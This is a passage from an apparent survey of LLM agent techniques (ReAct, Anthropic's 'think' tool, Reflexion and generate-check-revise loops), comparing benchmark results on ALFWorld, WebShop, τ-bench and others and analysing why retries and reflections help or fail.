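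To see why, Yao and colleagues labelled 200 HotpotQA attempts by hand, 50 correct and 50 incorrect from each method. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% of chain-of-thought's. These errors include a failure specific to ReAct, in which the model keeps repeating the same thoughts and actions. ReAct agents later showed the same failure in travel planning. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed searches that returned nothing useful.

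ReAct thus gave the model access to facts but made its reasoning somewhat worse. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the rigid alternation of thought, action and observation. They suspect the loops came from the decoding method, which always picked the most likely next token. On a task with several constraints, ReAct could help or hurt. An agent that never invents a room price is more likely to stay within a budget, but it still has to add up the prices correctly.

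ReAct prompting was the worst of the four basic methods on the smaller versions of PaLM, which have 8 and 62 billion parameters. After Yao and colleagues trained those models on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct became the best of the four.

### A simulated household and an online shop

The gains were larger on tasks that required many actions, such as those in ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house. The player has to complete one of six types of task, such as putting an object somewhere, heating an object and then putting it somewhere, or finding two objects and putting both away. A house can have more than 50 locations, and the player has to go to each one to see what is in it. If a command is impossible, the game returns "Nothing happens."

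On 134 games, the model succeeded 45% of the time with the best of six act-only prompts. With the corresponding ReAct prompts, it averaged 57%, ranging from 48% to 71%. BUTLER, an agent trained on about 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task, succeeded 37% of the time. Without thoughts, the model often lost track of where things were or failed to break the task into parts.

Yao and colleagues also tested thoughts that only described the current situation and what remained to be done, without breaking down the goal or working out where an object was likely to be. The best prompt of that kind reached 53%, so the content of the thoughts affected performance in this experiment.

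WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, comes closer to a problem with hard constraints. The agent has to buy a product that meets a customer's request, such as one for a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for less than $140. WebShop's two metrics are the average share of desired attributes that the purchase has and the share of purchases that meet every requirement, which corresponds to a final pass rate.

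| Method | Average share of attributes | Every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Act-only | 62.3% | 30.1% |
| ReAct | 66.6% | 40.0% |
| Trained on human demonstrations | 59.9% | 29.1% |
| Human experts | 82.1% | 59.6% |

Across 500 shopping requests, adding thoughts raised the average share of requirements met by about 4 percentage points, and the share of requests where the agent met every requirement by about 10. In its thoughts, the agent often compared a product's options with the request just before buying. This is evidence that ReAct can help an agent meet several requirements at once.

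However, all of WebShop's requirements apply to a single product. The agent can check them all on one page, and if the nightstand is too expensive, it can go back and look at another. It never has to divide a budget among several purchases, so an early choice can't make a later one unaffordable.

### Changing one part of the prompt at a time

A ReAct prompt contains thoughts, a particular arrangement of thoughts and actions, and complete solutions to similar tasks. Any of these could produce the gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) varies each one separately on ALFWorld's six task types. The two GPT-3.5 models played 134 games, and GPT-4 and Claude Opus played 60.

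They first moved all the thoughts to the front of each example. Since a player can't know in advance where an object will be, they reworded the thoughts as a conditional plan, such as taking the spray bottle once it is found. A second version also replaced the names of objects and places with general terms.

Next, they changed what the thoughts contained. In a placebo version, the thoughts contained encouragement to take a deep breath and work step by step. Another version reversed the order of sentences within each thought. Two more replaced advice about the next step with failed actions, one with a thought explaining the failure and one without.

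Finally, Verma and colleagues kept ReAct's format but changed the examples. They used synonyms for 36 objects and places, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", while the game kept its original words. They also changed the target location and added pointless repeated actions, or showed only the shortest solutions. The original prompt's two examples came from the same task type as the game being played. They replaced one or both with examples from another type, or gave one example of every type.

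| Success on ALFWorld | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct prompt | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| Thoughts at the front | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Thoughts at the front, names removed | 41.0% | 50.7% | 33.3% | 46.6% |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Sentences reversed | 28.3% | 42.5% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
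| Failed actions | 43.3% | 47.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| Failed actions with explanations | 41.6% | 44.7% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Synonyms in the examples | 1.6% | 47.6% | 13.3% | 50.0% |
| Different target, repeated actions | 30.0% | 42.5% | 23.3% | 46.6% |
| Shortest solutions only | 20.1% | 39.5% | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| One example of every task type | 32.0% | too long | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| One example from another task type | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 60.0% |
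| Both examples from another task type | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

All three GPT models did much better when the thoughts all came before the actions instead of alternating with them, so the alternation wasn't what made ReAct work for these models. With placebo thoughts in place of real ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo did about as well and GPT-4 did better. Verma and colleagues conclude that neither the placement nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's success, and that the models mostly imitate examples that resemble the task.

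Claude Opus doesn't fit this conclusion as well. Its score fell 6.6 points when the thoughts were moved to the front, but that is only four games out of 60 and could easily be chance. With placebo thoughts it succeeded in sixteen fewer games, which is much harder to dismiss. Claude Opus had the highest score of the models with the original prompt and the largest drop with placebo thoughts.

The evidence about examples is more consistent. Every model fell below 7% when both examples came from another task type. Missing commands could explain part of the drop, since an agent that has seen only examples of putting things down may not know the command for heating something. But GPT-3.5 Instruct also fell from 52% to 9% when it had to put away two objects after seeing examples with one, even though those examples contained every command it needed.

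Moving the thoughts to the front didn't remove this dependence. GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate with that arrangement still fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when both examples came from another task type.

### Removing the thoughts altogether

The 2024 experiments did not include a version without thoughts. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) added one in the journal version of the study, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* Removing thoughts raised GPT-3.5 Turbo from 27.6% to 34.3% and GPT-4 from 26.7% to 70.0%, but lowered GPT-3.5 Instruct from 50.7% to 44.0% and Claude Opus from 56.6% to 43.3%. Bhambri and colleagues understate the harm to GPT-4 when they call the influence of thoughts minimal.

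One of their transcripts shows how a thought can do harm. The agent had to put a pencil it had found on a shelf. It reached an empty shelf, wrote that it needed a different shelf because this one was empty, and wandered around the room until it failed. With the plan written at the front, the agent completed the same task.

The exact numbers are uncertain. GPT-3.5 Instruct scored 44.7% with the original prompt in the first version of the study and 50.7% in the second. Compared with the higher score, several changes that had looked harmless or helpful for that model lower its performance. The journal version gives margins of error of up to about 10 points, which would be right for 100 games, but with 60 games the margin is closer to 13.

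Output format also affected the results, so low scores in this experiment don't necessarily mean poor planning. GPT-4o, a newer model, failed every game under every prompt because it added justifications to its commands, which the game couldn't parse.

Bhambri and colleagues also tried WebShop, where no model met all the requirements in more than 8% of cases with any prompt. PaLM had reached 40% with ReAct. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the rate was lower because their randomly chosen requests resembled the examples less than the original requests did. That seems unlikely to explain so large a drop, because Yao and colleagues had used a single example for 500 varied requests. Success was so rare that the differences between prompts mean little.

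None of this tests a global constraint. ALFWorld has no budget, and its tasks rarely involve requirements that compete for the same resource. The game rejects impossible actions immediately, and most mistakes only waste time. Still, if an agent that has seen an example of putting away one object can't manage two, an example of a one-city trip in a travel prompt may be poor preparation for planning a three-city trip.

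### Agents that must obey written rules

Companies that use agents for customer service usually give them a written policy, which may limit what the agent can refund or require it to check a customer's details before acting. τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether agents follow such policies in a simulated shop and airline. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model and uses tools to read and change a database.

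*PolicyGuide* (2026) says that τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, includes tasks where the agent has to make the right change and tasks where it has to refuse a request that breaks the policy. A task counts as solved only if the database ends up in the correct state and a set of statements about the conversation is true, so one forbidden change is enough to fail, as with any hard constraint.

By the time τ-bench appeared, developers had largely replaced plain-text actions with native function calling. The developer gives the model a list of tools, and the model is trained to reply with the name of a tool and its inputs in a fixed format. τ-bench compared function calling with plain-text ReAct and act-only prompting, and function calling did best. The format of the actions also differed, so this result doesn't show that thoughts are useless.

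Even with function calling, GPT-4o solved only about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. It was also inconsistent. τ-bench measures consistency with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate trials of the same task, and GPT-4o's pass^8 on the shop tasks was about 25%. If it had a 61% chance of solving every task on each trial, pass^8 would be only about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

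Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested putting thoughts back into function calling by giving Claude a tool whose only input is a thought (*The "think" tool*, 2025). Willison (2025) reproduces the tool's definition in *The "think" tool*. By this definition, the tool adds the thought to the log but obtains no new information and changes no database. In the notation of Yao and colleagues, the thought is an element of L that the model can choose as if it were an action.

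Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the airline tasks with and without the tool. One version of the prompt also included examples of how to think, such as listing the rules that apply to the request. Anthropic also tested extended thinking, a setting in which Claude reasons at length before it responds.

| Airline tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | One trial | All of five trials |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tool nor extended thinking | 33.2% | 10.0% |
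| "Think" tool | 40.4% | 10.0% |
| Extended thinking | 41.2% | 16.0% |
| "Think" tool with examples of how to think | 58.4% | 34.0% |

The text of Anthropic's post gives slightly different figures for one trial, 57.0% for the best version and 37.0% for the baseline. Either way, the tool alone brought a small gain that had disappeared by the fifth trial. The large, lasting gain came when the prompt also demonstrated how to check a request against the policy. This resembles the Blocksworld result, where "Let's think step by step" helped little but describing a method helped a lot. But Anthropic doesn't report results for the instructions without the tool, so it is unclear how much the tool contributed.

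In the shop, where the policy is simpler, the tool raised success from 78.3% to 81.2% without any extra instructions. In December 2025, Anthropic added a note to the post recommending extended thinking over the tool in most cases, because extended thinking had improved since the post was published.

Other work on these benchmarks also suggests that specific checks help. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), a trained model wrote prompts for another model. On a version of τ-bench without the simulated customer, the success rate rose by about 17 points to 91.3% on retail tasks and by about 18 points to 83.3% on airline tasks. The successful prompts enforced a strict order of steps and drew attention to the constraints.

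*Reinforced Agent* (2026) added a second model that reviewed each tool call before it took effect. A typical error was booking a flight without first checking for seats. On τ²-bench, average success rose from 48.7% to 55.8%, and policy violations fell from 31% to 18% of failures. But the reviewer also objected to correct tool calls and pushed the agent into saying too much.

Performance can still vary a good deal between sets of rules. Oh and colleagues found that Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese model released in 2026, solved 96.5% of the telecoms tasks in τ²-bench but only 44.7% of the retail tasks.

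### What "ReAct" means in newer studies

Function calling has also made the name "ReAct" less precise. *VAKRA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that combine tools and document searches, runs every model in a "ReAct agent" from a software library. This is a bare loop with no planner, used so that scores would reflect the model. *Turbo Harness* (2026) instead treats the basic loop of tool calls as the default, and uses "ReAct" for a version with worked examples and an instruction to write a thought with every action.

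The same system could therefore be the ReAct agent in one study and the baseline for ReAct in another. When a newer paper reports that a method beats ReAct, the ReAct agent in that comparison may not have been required to write thoughts. It may also use a model that reasons before each tool call without being asked, as many now do.

*DeReAct* (Vohra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of ReAct close to the original, but without worked examples. Its prompt instructs the agent to produce exactly one thought and one action at a time and not to plan several steps ahead, which is unhelpful for a trip with a tight budget.

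A ReAct agent approves its own actions and decides for itself when it has finished. DeReAct, a proposed alternative, keeps the same prompt for the main model and adds two other models. One can block an action before it happens. The other keeps a record of facts that the observations support, and rejects a final answer if the record doesn't justify it. The tests covered GAIA, a set of questions that require research with tools, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

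| Success in one attempt | GAIA, ReAct | GAIA, DeReAct | SWE-bench, ReAct | SWE-bench, DeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 34.9% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3% | 54.5% | 48.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 65.6% |

The ReAct columns show how well the plain loop worked with models from 2025. Vohra and colleagues didn't test an act-only version, so the columns don't show how much the thoughts contributed. The extra checks helped the weakest model most and made no clear difference to the strongest model's accuracy.

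Vohra and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether the agent in each GAIA attempt had used the sources the question required and stayed within its limits. With ReAct, Qwen3-Coder met both requirements in 57.3% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 82.7%. An admission of guessing appeared in 21.0% of Opus 4.5's attempts. DeReAct raised Opus 4.5's rate of meeting both requirements to 89.1% and cut admitted guessing to 15.1%, at about 2.9 times the cost.

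## Reflexion: retrying with a written account of the failure

A ReAct agent can correct itself only during an attempt. If it submits a trip plan that breaks a rule, a second attempt would start from the same prompt as the first. Reflexion adds a note about the failure to the prompt for the next attempt. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, call this "verbal reinforcement" because text replaces the weight updates used in ordinary reinforcement learning.

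### The loop step by step

Reflexion has an actor, an evaluator and a reflection model. The actor is a language model that attempts the task using chain-of-thought or ReAct. The evaluator can be a language model, a hand-written rule or a set of tests. The reflection model has its own prompt but can be the same language model as the actor.

1. The actor reads the task and the memory, which is empty at first, and makes attempt t. This produces a record τₜ of its thoughts, actions and observations.
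2. The evaluator E gives the attempt a score, rₜ = E(τₜ). If the score counts as a success, the loop ends.
3. Otherwise, the reflection model reads τₜ, rₜ and the memory, and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. The program adds this account to the memory, resets the environment and goes back to step 1, unless the attempts have run out.

Normally, only the reflections carry over from one attempt to the next. Shinn and colleagues kept the last one to three, because the models of 2023 could read only a limited amount of text. With a memory of three, the agent loses its first reflection after the fourth failure and can make the same mistake again.

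### From a verdict to a diagnosis

Suppose an agent never looks up hotel A's rules and gives the traveller with the dog a plan to drive and stay there for $520. The plan's only fault is that it breaks the hotel's three-night minimum stay.

If the evaluator returns only "failed", the reflection model has to guess why, because the minimum stay isn't in the record. A plausible reflection would be that the plan cost too much and that the agent should pick the cheapest hotel next time. That would lead the agent to hotel C, which bans the dog. A more useful reflection would be that the agent never checked hotel A's rules and should do so before booking. If the evaluator instead returns "the hotel requires three nights", the reflection model needs to do little more than repeat that message, and the agent can move on to hotel B.

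An agent told only that its plan failed can rule out one of the six combinations of transport and hotel. If it tried them in random order without repeats, it would need 3.5 attempts on average to find the one that works. An agent told that the plan failed because of hotel A's minimum stay can rule out two combinations, because flying doesn't change the minimum stay.

Violations of global constraints are harder to diagnose, even when the evaluator names them. The plan to fly and stay at hotel B costs $740, which is $140 over budget. That result doesn't show which purchase to change. Moving to the cheapest hotel would save only $100, but driving instead of flying would save exactly $140.

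### Who judged success in the original experiments

Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on several kinds of task, and a different judge decided in each whether the agent should try again.

In ALFWorld, the simulated household, the game signals when a task is complete but not when an attempt has become hopeless. Shinn and colleagues therefore wrote a rule that ended an attempt if the agent repeated an action and received the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. Using this rule and written reflections, a ReAct agent based on GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of retries. Its completion rate was 22 percentage points higher than that of the same agent retrying without reflections.

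In one Reflexion example, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The mug and the lamp were both on desk 1, but the agent picked up the mug, went to desk 2 and tried to use the lamp there. Its reflection recorded that the lamp was on desk 1, and the second attempt succeeded in three actions. The reflection was mostly a fact about the room, which was still true because the game resets to the same state. A hotel's minimum stay would be just as useful to an agent planning a trip.

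For HotpotQA, the questions about Wikipedia, the judge compared each answer with the true one, which a user asking a real question wouldn't have. Reflexion raised GPT-4's accuracy from 39% to 51% when it used ReAct to search for information, and from 68% to 80% when it used chain-of-thought and already had the right passages. The agent never saw the true answer, but the judge stopped it as soon as it answered correctly, so a correct answer could never turn into a wrong one.

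The programming experiments were closer to real use because the model wrote its own tests, up to six per problem. It revised its program until the program passed these tests or the attempts ran out. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short programming problems, and the Rust version of HumanEval used only 50 hard ones.

| GPT-4 | One attempt | Reflexion | Passed the model's tests but wrong | Failed the model's tests but right |
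|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80% | 91% | 1% | 40% |
| HumanEval, Rust | 60% | 68% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Python | 80% | 77% | 16% | 59% |
| MBPP, Rust | 71% | 75% | 16% | 51% |

The last two columns show the share of passing programs that were wrong and the share of failing programs that were correct. Shinn and colleagues attribute the drop on MBPP in Python to wrong programs that passed the tests, which the agent submitted too early. But the share of passing programs that were wrong was the same in Rust, where Reflexion helped. The Python tests also had the highest share of failing programs that were correct, and an agent that revises a correct program can break it.

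The appendix reports a failure on WebShop, the simulated online shop. Of the original tests, this one most resembles a task with hard constraints. Shinn and colleagues ran a ReAct agent with Reflexion on 100 shopping requests and stopped after four attempts because it wasn't improving on ReAct alone. The agent's reflections were unhelpful, and the researchers suggest that the shop's search engine requires more varied queries than the agent tried.

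### Separating the note from the extra attempts

Reflexion gives an agent more attempts, a signal for when to stop, and written reflections on its failures. Any of these can raise the success rate, and extra attempts can do so even if the agent learns nothing between them.

Shinn and colleagues tested the signal and the reflections separately on the 50 Rust problems.

| Own tests | Reflection | Solved |
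|---|---|---|
| no | no | 60% |
| yes | no | 60% |
| no | yes | 52% |
| yes | yes | 68% |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when its program was right, so it kept editing and did worse than with a single attempt. With tests but no reflections, it found errors but failed to fix them. It beat a single attempt only when it had both. However, each gap of 8 points is four problems, so the pattern could be partly due to chance.

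In ALFWorld, the agent that retried without reflections stopped improving after six or seven attempts, while the Reflexion agent kept improving. Its 22-point lead therefore can't come from extra attempts alone.

The HotpotQA experiment had two controls. One was plain retrying, which never solved a question that the agent had failed the first time. The other put the record of the last failed attempt in the prompt, without a reflection. Reflexion gained 14 points over chain-of-thought but only 8 over this second control, so a good part of the benefit came from seeing the earlier attempt.

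The result for plain retrying is surprising, because the model chose its words with some randomness and should sometimes have reached the right answer by chance. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o-mini in *VRL-Bench*. Plain retrying raised accuracy from 36% to 50% over five attempts, and Reflexion reached 49%, so extra attempts could account for Reflexion's whole gain on this test.

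In ALFWorld, Bai and colleagues found that Reflexion solved 76.1% of tasks within six attempts and plain retrying solved 74.6%. Reflexion solved 15 tasks that plain retrying missed, but missed 13 that plain retrying solved. When the program had a one-in-four chance of hiding the reflections before each retry, success rose to 81.3%. A reflection can help the agent fix a mistake, but it can also commit the agent to a wrong explanation when a fresh start would have worked better.

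They also used newer, inexpensive models to compare the two methods on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a collection of small tasks on web pages. For each task, the methods shared a first attempt, and each had up to five more.

| Solved within six attempts | Plain retry | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% |
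| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0% | 51.0% |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0% | 55.0% |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0% | 46.0% |

Reflexion did better in four settings and worse in two. Its 16-point gain with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop is too large to be chance, so the failure reported in 2023 doesn't hold for every model. The 4-point loss with GLM is a difference of only four shopping requests.

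In one WebShop case, after a failed first attempt, the agent without reflections tried a different product and succeeded, while the Reflexion agent read its own account of the failure and failed five more times. Bai and colleagues therefore propose a variant, VEX², in which the model lists several approaches after each failure and divides the remaining attempts among them. VEX² beat plain retrying in all six settings, by 1.6 to 17 points, although the gains with GLM could be due to chance.

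Results in software repair are similar. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), an agent retried 181 failed attempts to fix real bugs in Python programs. A plain retry succeeded in 29.8% of cases. Adding a reflection raised that by about 7 percentage points, so most of a Reflexion agent's success on its second attempt would have come from retrying alone. Giving the agent the history of the failed attempt instead worked at least as well as a reflection and cost less, but the improvement over a plain retry wasn't statistically significant.

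### Reflections that repeat a mistake

Reflexion has no step that checks whether a reflection is true. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) searched published logs of Reflexion runs for false reflections that persisted from one attempt to the next. Nearly all of their evidence comes from GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

They measured how often an agent repeated itself:

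Reflection repetition rate = reflections that nearly copy an earlier one ÷ all reflections after the first

A reflection counts as a near copy if it scores at least 0.85 out of 1 on a standard measure of text similarity to an earlier reflection. If an agent writes five reflections and two are near copies, the near-copy rate is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, because the first reflection has no earlier one to copy. Dixit and colleagues call the memory "frozen" when the rate is 0.5 or above.

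In the ALFWorld logs, the agent needed at least one reflection in 50 of 134 tasks, and its memory was frozen in 16 of those 50. Those 16 tasks averaged 7.6 attempts, compared with 1.5 for the tasks in which the reflections kept changing. Part of this difference comes from the measure itself, because an agent that succeeds after one or two reflections has had little chance to repeat itself.

Dixit and colleagues then found that none of the 121 reflections in the 16 frozen cases named the object the task was about. In one case, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The prompt had included the correct task at the start of every attempt.

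A rate of exactly zero could also mean that the analysis matched some logs with the wrong tasks. Dixit and colleagues report that each of the 16 tasks took between 2 and 14 attempts to solve in the original logs, but the same table gives the number solved as zero. It is also odd that the agent's notes were about a tomato if it did eventually put the mug in the coffee machine.

#### Frozen memory and the type of feedback

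Dixit and colleagues also looked at logs from other tests, to see whether more specific feedback led to less repetition.

| Test | Feedback after an attempt | Frozen cases |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | success or failure | 55 of 67 (82%) |
| ALFWorld | success or failure | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| HumanEval | results of individual tests | 4 of 23 (17%) |

The 46% also reported for HotpotQA is the share of questions the agent never answered correctly in seven attempts, so it doesn't belong in the comparison.

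Their explanation is that a model given only a verdict has to invent a cause, whereas a failed test shows which input produced the wrong result. The WebShop logs support this. Of 218 reflections in frozen cases, 121 described what had happened, such as clicking on the wrong item, without saying whether the size, the colour or the price was the problem, which is information a planner with several hard constraints needs. But shopping, housework and programming differ in many ways besides their feedback, and ALFWorld and WebShop differ greatly even though they give the same kind of feedback. The table therefore can't show how much the feedback matters.

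#### Removing and repairing the memory

To test whether the reflections did harm, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 frozen tasks and erased the memory before every attempt. GPT-3.5 solved two on the first attempt, which had taken seven and eight attempts with reflections. It failed the other 14 in all ten attempts.

Dixit and colleagues conclude that memory harmed the agent in the two tasks and that the other 14 were too hard for it either way. The first conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a Reflexion agent also has an empty memory on its first attempt, so erasing the memory can't have changed the result of that attempt. Still, the reruns suggest that the two tasks were easy, which makes a long series of failures with reflections suspicious. If the list of attempts is right, the agent had originally solved ten of the other 14 tasks within ten attempts while using its reflections,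 so the memory may have helped more often than it hurt.

They then tried to repair the reflections. A program searched each failed attempt for actions that the agent kept repeating and actions that got the response "Nothing happens" from the game. It added these actions and the task to the reflection prompt, and told the model not to invent its own interpretation. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10.

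The agent still solved only 3 of the 16 tasks, one more than without any memory. In the additional task, the agent had been following an old plan for finding a lamp. It succeeded on the fourth attempt, after the program pointed out the failed action. Naming the right object is also an easy test to pass, because the new prompt stated the task just above the list of failures.

After the same kind of repair, the agent still solved two of the four frozen HumanEval problems. One of the two was new, replacing a problem it had solved before the repair. It solved the new one on its first attempt, before writing any reflections.

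GPT-4o-mini named the right object in all 142 of its reflections on the 16 frozen ALFWorld tasks, without any repair, but it solved only two of the tasks. Some of its reflections were numbered lists of advice, which the agent copied into its commands, and the game couldn't parse the resulting commands.

*BenchTrace* (2026) checks separately whether a reflection recognises that something failed, finds the step at which it failed, and explains why. Agents were significantly better at avoiding the same failure when all three were right. Reflections that found the step without the right explanation were associated with worse results. In the dog trip, a reflection might correctly blame the hotel booking but give the price as the reason, and the agent would then book the hotel that bans dogs.

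### Strong models and feedback that names the defect

*DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on problems with many constraints, such as cutting stock, assigning jobs and scheduling shifts. The models had to write a program that solved each problem by a prescribed method, which splits a large problem into smaller ones and passes information between them.

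To pass, a program had to finish within 60 seconds, return a solution that met every constraint, follow the prescribed method, and come within 1% of the best possible result. Ordinary code checked everything except the method, which GPT-6 Astra judged by reading the program. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed all 81 problems on the first attempt, so they had no failures to retry.

The other ten models failed on 119 first attempts. Cheng and colleagues followed each failure with two separate series of retries, one in which the model started afresh and one in which it used reflection. After one retry, the models had solved 67 of the 119 by starting afresh and 94 with reflection. The gap narrowed with more attempts. By the tenth attempt, nine of the 12 models had solved every problem by starting afresh, and ten had done so with reflection.

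The benefit of reflection depended heavily on the kind of failure. Many programs labelled a solution "optimal" without proving that no better one existed. Claude Sonnet 5 made 92 of the 96 attempts rejected for this. The judge identified the defect in its explanation. After the judge rejected a program's method, for this or another reason, the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When a solution wasn't good enough, the only feedback was that the result had to improve, and reflection helped much less. For GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, starting afresh did slightly better than reflection on the first retry.

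This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reflection, because the reflecting agent also had its previous program and the judge's explanation, while the agent that started afresh had neither. An agent given both without writing a diagnosis might have done as well. The result still suggests that it would be worth telling a trip planner "the hotel requires three nights" before it retries, whether or not it writes a reflection.

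### When the note replaces the record

In Mastermind, a player tries to work out a hidden code and learns after each guess how close it was. Each answer is a hard constraint, because the true code has to be consistent with it. If the player guesses 123 and learns that none of those digits is in the code, every later guess should avoid 1, 2 and 3. An agent that forgets an answer may waste a guess on a code it could have ruled out.

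*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of learning from experience using Mastermind and a maze game. An agent played each game three times with the same hidden code or maze. The baseline agent kept the full record of the earlier rounds, while the Reflexion agent received a written lesson in place of most of it.

| Solved in at least one of three rounds | Full record | Reflexion |
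|---|---|---|
| Mastermind, gpt-oss-120b | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| Mastermind, Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Maze, gpt-oss-120b | 60.7% | 51.9% |
| Maze, Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 46.5% |

With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the two Mastermind agents had similar success rates in the first round, 10% and 12%. By the third round, the agent with the full record succeeded 65% of the time and the Reflexion agent 13%. The stronger model could evidently use the earlier answers to narrow down the code, and a short lesson didn't preserve those answers. The smaller Qwen3-8B did slightly better with the lesson, perhaps because it made poor use of the long record.

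This version of Reflexion adds a lesson but also removes information, so the loss shows the danger of summarising constraints and doesn't show that lessons are harmful. If a travel-planning agent replaces "hotel A requires three nights, hotel C bans dogs" with "check the hotel rules more carefully", it no longer has the specific rules it learned.

Reflexion did better on physics puzzles by Chandra and colleagues, in which the agent places a ball so that the resulting collisions move other objects to a target. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the success rate rose from 11.0% with ReAct to 21.3% with Reflexion on one kind of puzzle, and from 20.0% to 32.0% on another. The Reflexion agent had two shorter attempts and the ReAct agent had one long one, but both used about 20 turns on average. The comparison didn't include an agent that restarted halfway without a reflection, so some of the gain may have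 come from abandoning a bad approach rather than from the reflection itself. GPT-6 Astra reached 92% and 56% on the same two kinds of puzzle with ReAct alone.

On easier puzzles, the results depended on model size. Reflexion raised Qwen2.5-7B from 63.3% to 76.0% on one puzzle and from 12.0% to 27.9% on another. The 3-billion-parameter version fell from 8.3% to 2.0% on the first and barely changed on the second. Shinn and colleagues had also seen no gain with a weak model and concluded that useful self-correction appears only in stronger ones.

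### Long tasks with tools

*Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes Reflexion as a baseline for its method, which trains a model to recover from errors. All the scores below are for Qwen3-8B on benchmarks that require an agent to use tools.

| Benchmark | Base model | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 26.2 | 34.5 |
| BFCL V4 | 40.4 | 42.7 |
| ACEBench | 54.0 | 64.0 |
| ToolSandbox | 69.1 | 75.4 |
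| VitaBench | 11.4 | 6.8 |

Reflexion raised the score on four benchmarks, including τ²-bench, where the agent must follow a company's written policy. It lowered the score on VitaBench, which has the longest tasks. Those tasks involve food delivery, services in shops and restaurants, online travel bookings, and combinations of the three.

Most of the drop came from the tasks in shops and restaurants, where the score fell from 24.8 to 11.0. The score fell from 4.0 to 2.0 on travel bookings and from 1.2 to 1.0 on the combined tasks. The base model could solve almost none of the combined tasks, so they provide little evidence that Reflexion gets worse as tasks get longer.

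Dong and colleagues attribute the drop to the model diagnosing its own failure. If a tool returns a wrong result in the right format, such as an outdated hotel price, nothing in the record contradicts the agent's plan. The agent then tends to repeat the plan in its reflection and try it again.

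## The source of feedback: self-critique, external checkers and solvers

A retry can help only if something detects that the last attempt failed. In the Reflexion experiments, this feedback often came from a game's signal or a comparison with the true answer, but a traveller can't provide either. A planning agent therefore needs another source of feedback, which could be the model itself, a separate program that checks plans, or a solver that takes over the planning.

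### The generate-check-revise loop

In a generate-check-revise loop, a model proposes a plan and a checker accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model revises the plan, often with the checker's comments in its prompt. The loop ends when the checker accepts a plan or the rounds run out.

The checker can make two kinds of error. It can accept a bad plan, such as driving to hotel A despite the three-night minimum, in which case the loop stops and the traveller gets a plan that doesn't work. It can also reject a good plan, so that the model revises a plan that already works. In the dog trip, a checker might reject driving to hotel B because that plan uses the whole budget. No other plan works, so any revision would fail.

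Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 plans correct on its first attempt, and its checker rejects 80% of correct plans and accepts 20% of incorrect ones. The loop keeps 10 correct plans and 10 incorrect ones, and sends the other 80 back for revision. If 30% of the revised plans are correct, that adds 24, for a total of 34. Without checking, the model would have scored 50. A checker that made no errors would have sent back only the 50 incorrect plans, and the same 30% success rate would have added 15, for a total of 65.

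Part of the loss comes from the revisions, which in this example are worse than the first attempts. If they were just as good, the loop would score 50, the same as without a checker. More generally, let s be the probability that a plan is right, r the probability that the checker rejects a good plan, and a the probability that it accepts a bad one. Then:

Share of accepted plans that are right = s(1 − r) ÷ [s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a]

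This is higher than s only if 1 − r is greater than a, that is, if the checker accepts good plans more often than bad ones. The checker in the example accepts 20% of both, so a plan it approves is no more likely to be good than any other.

### GPT-4 as its own checker

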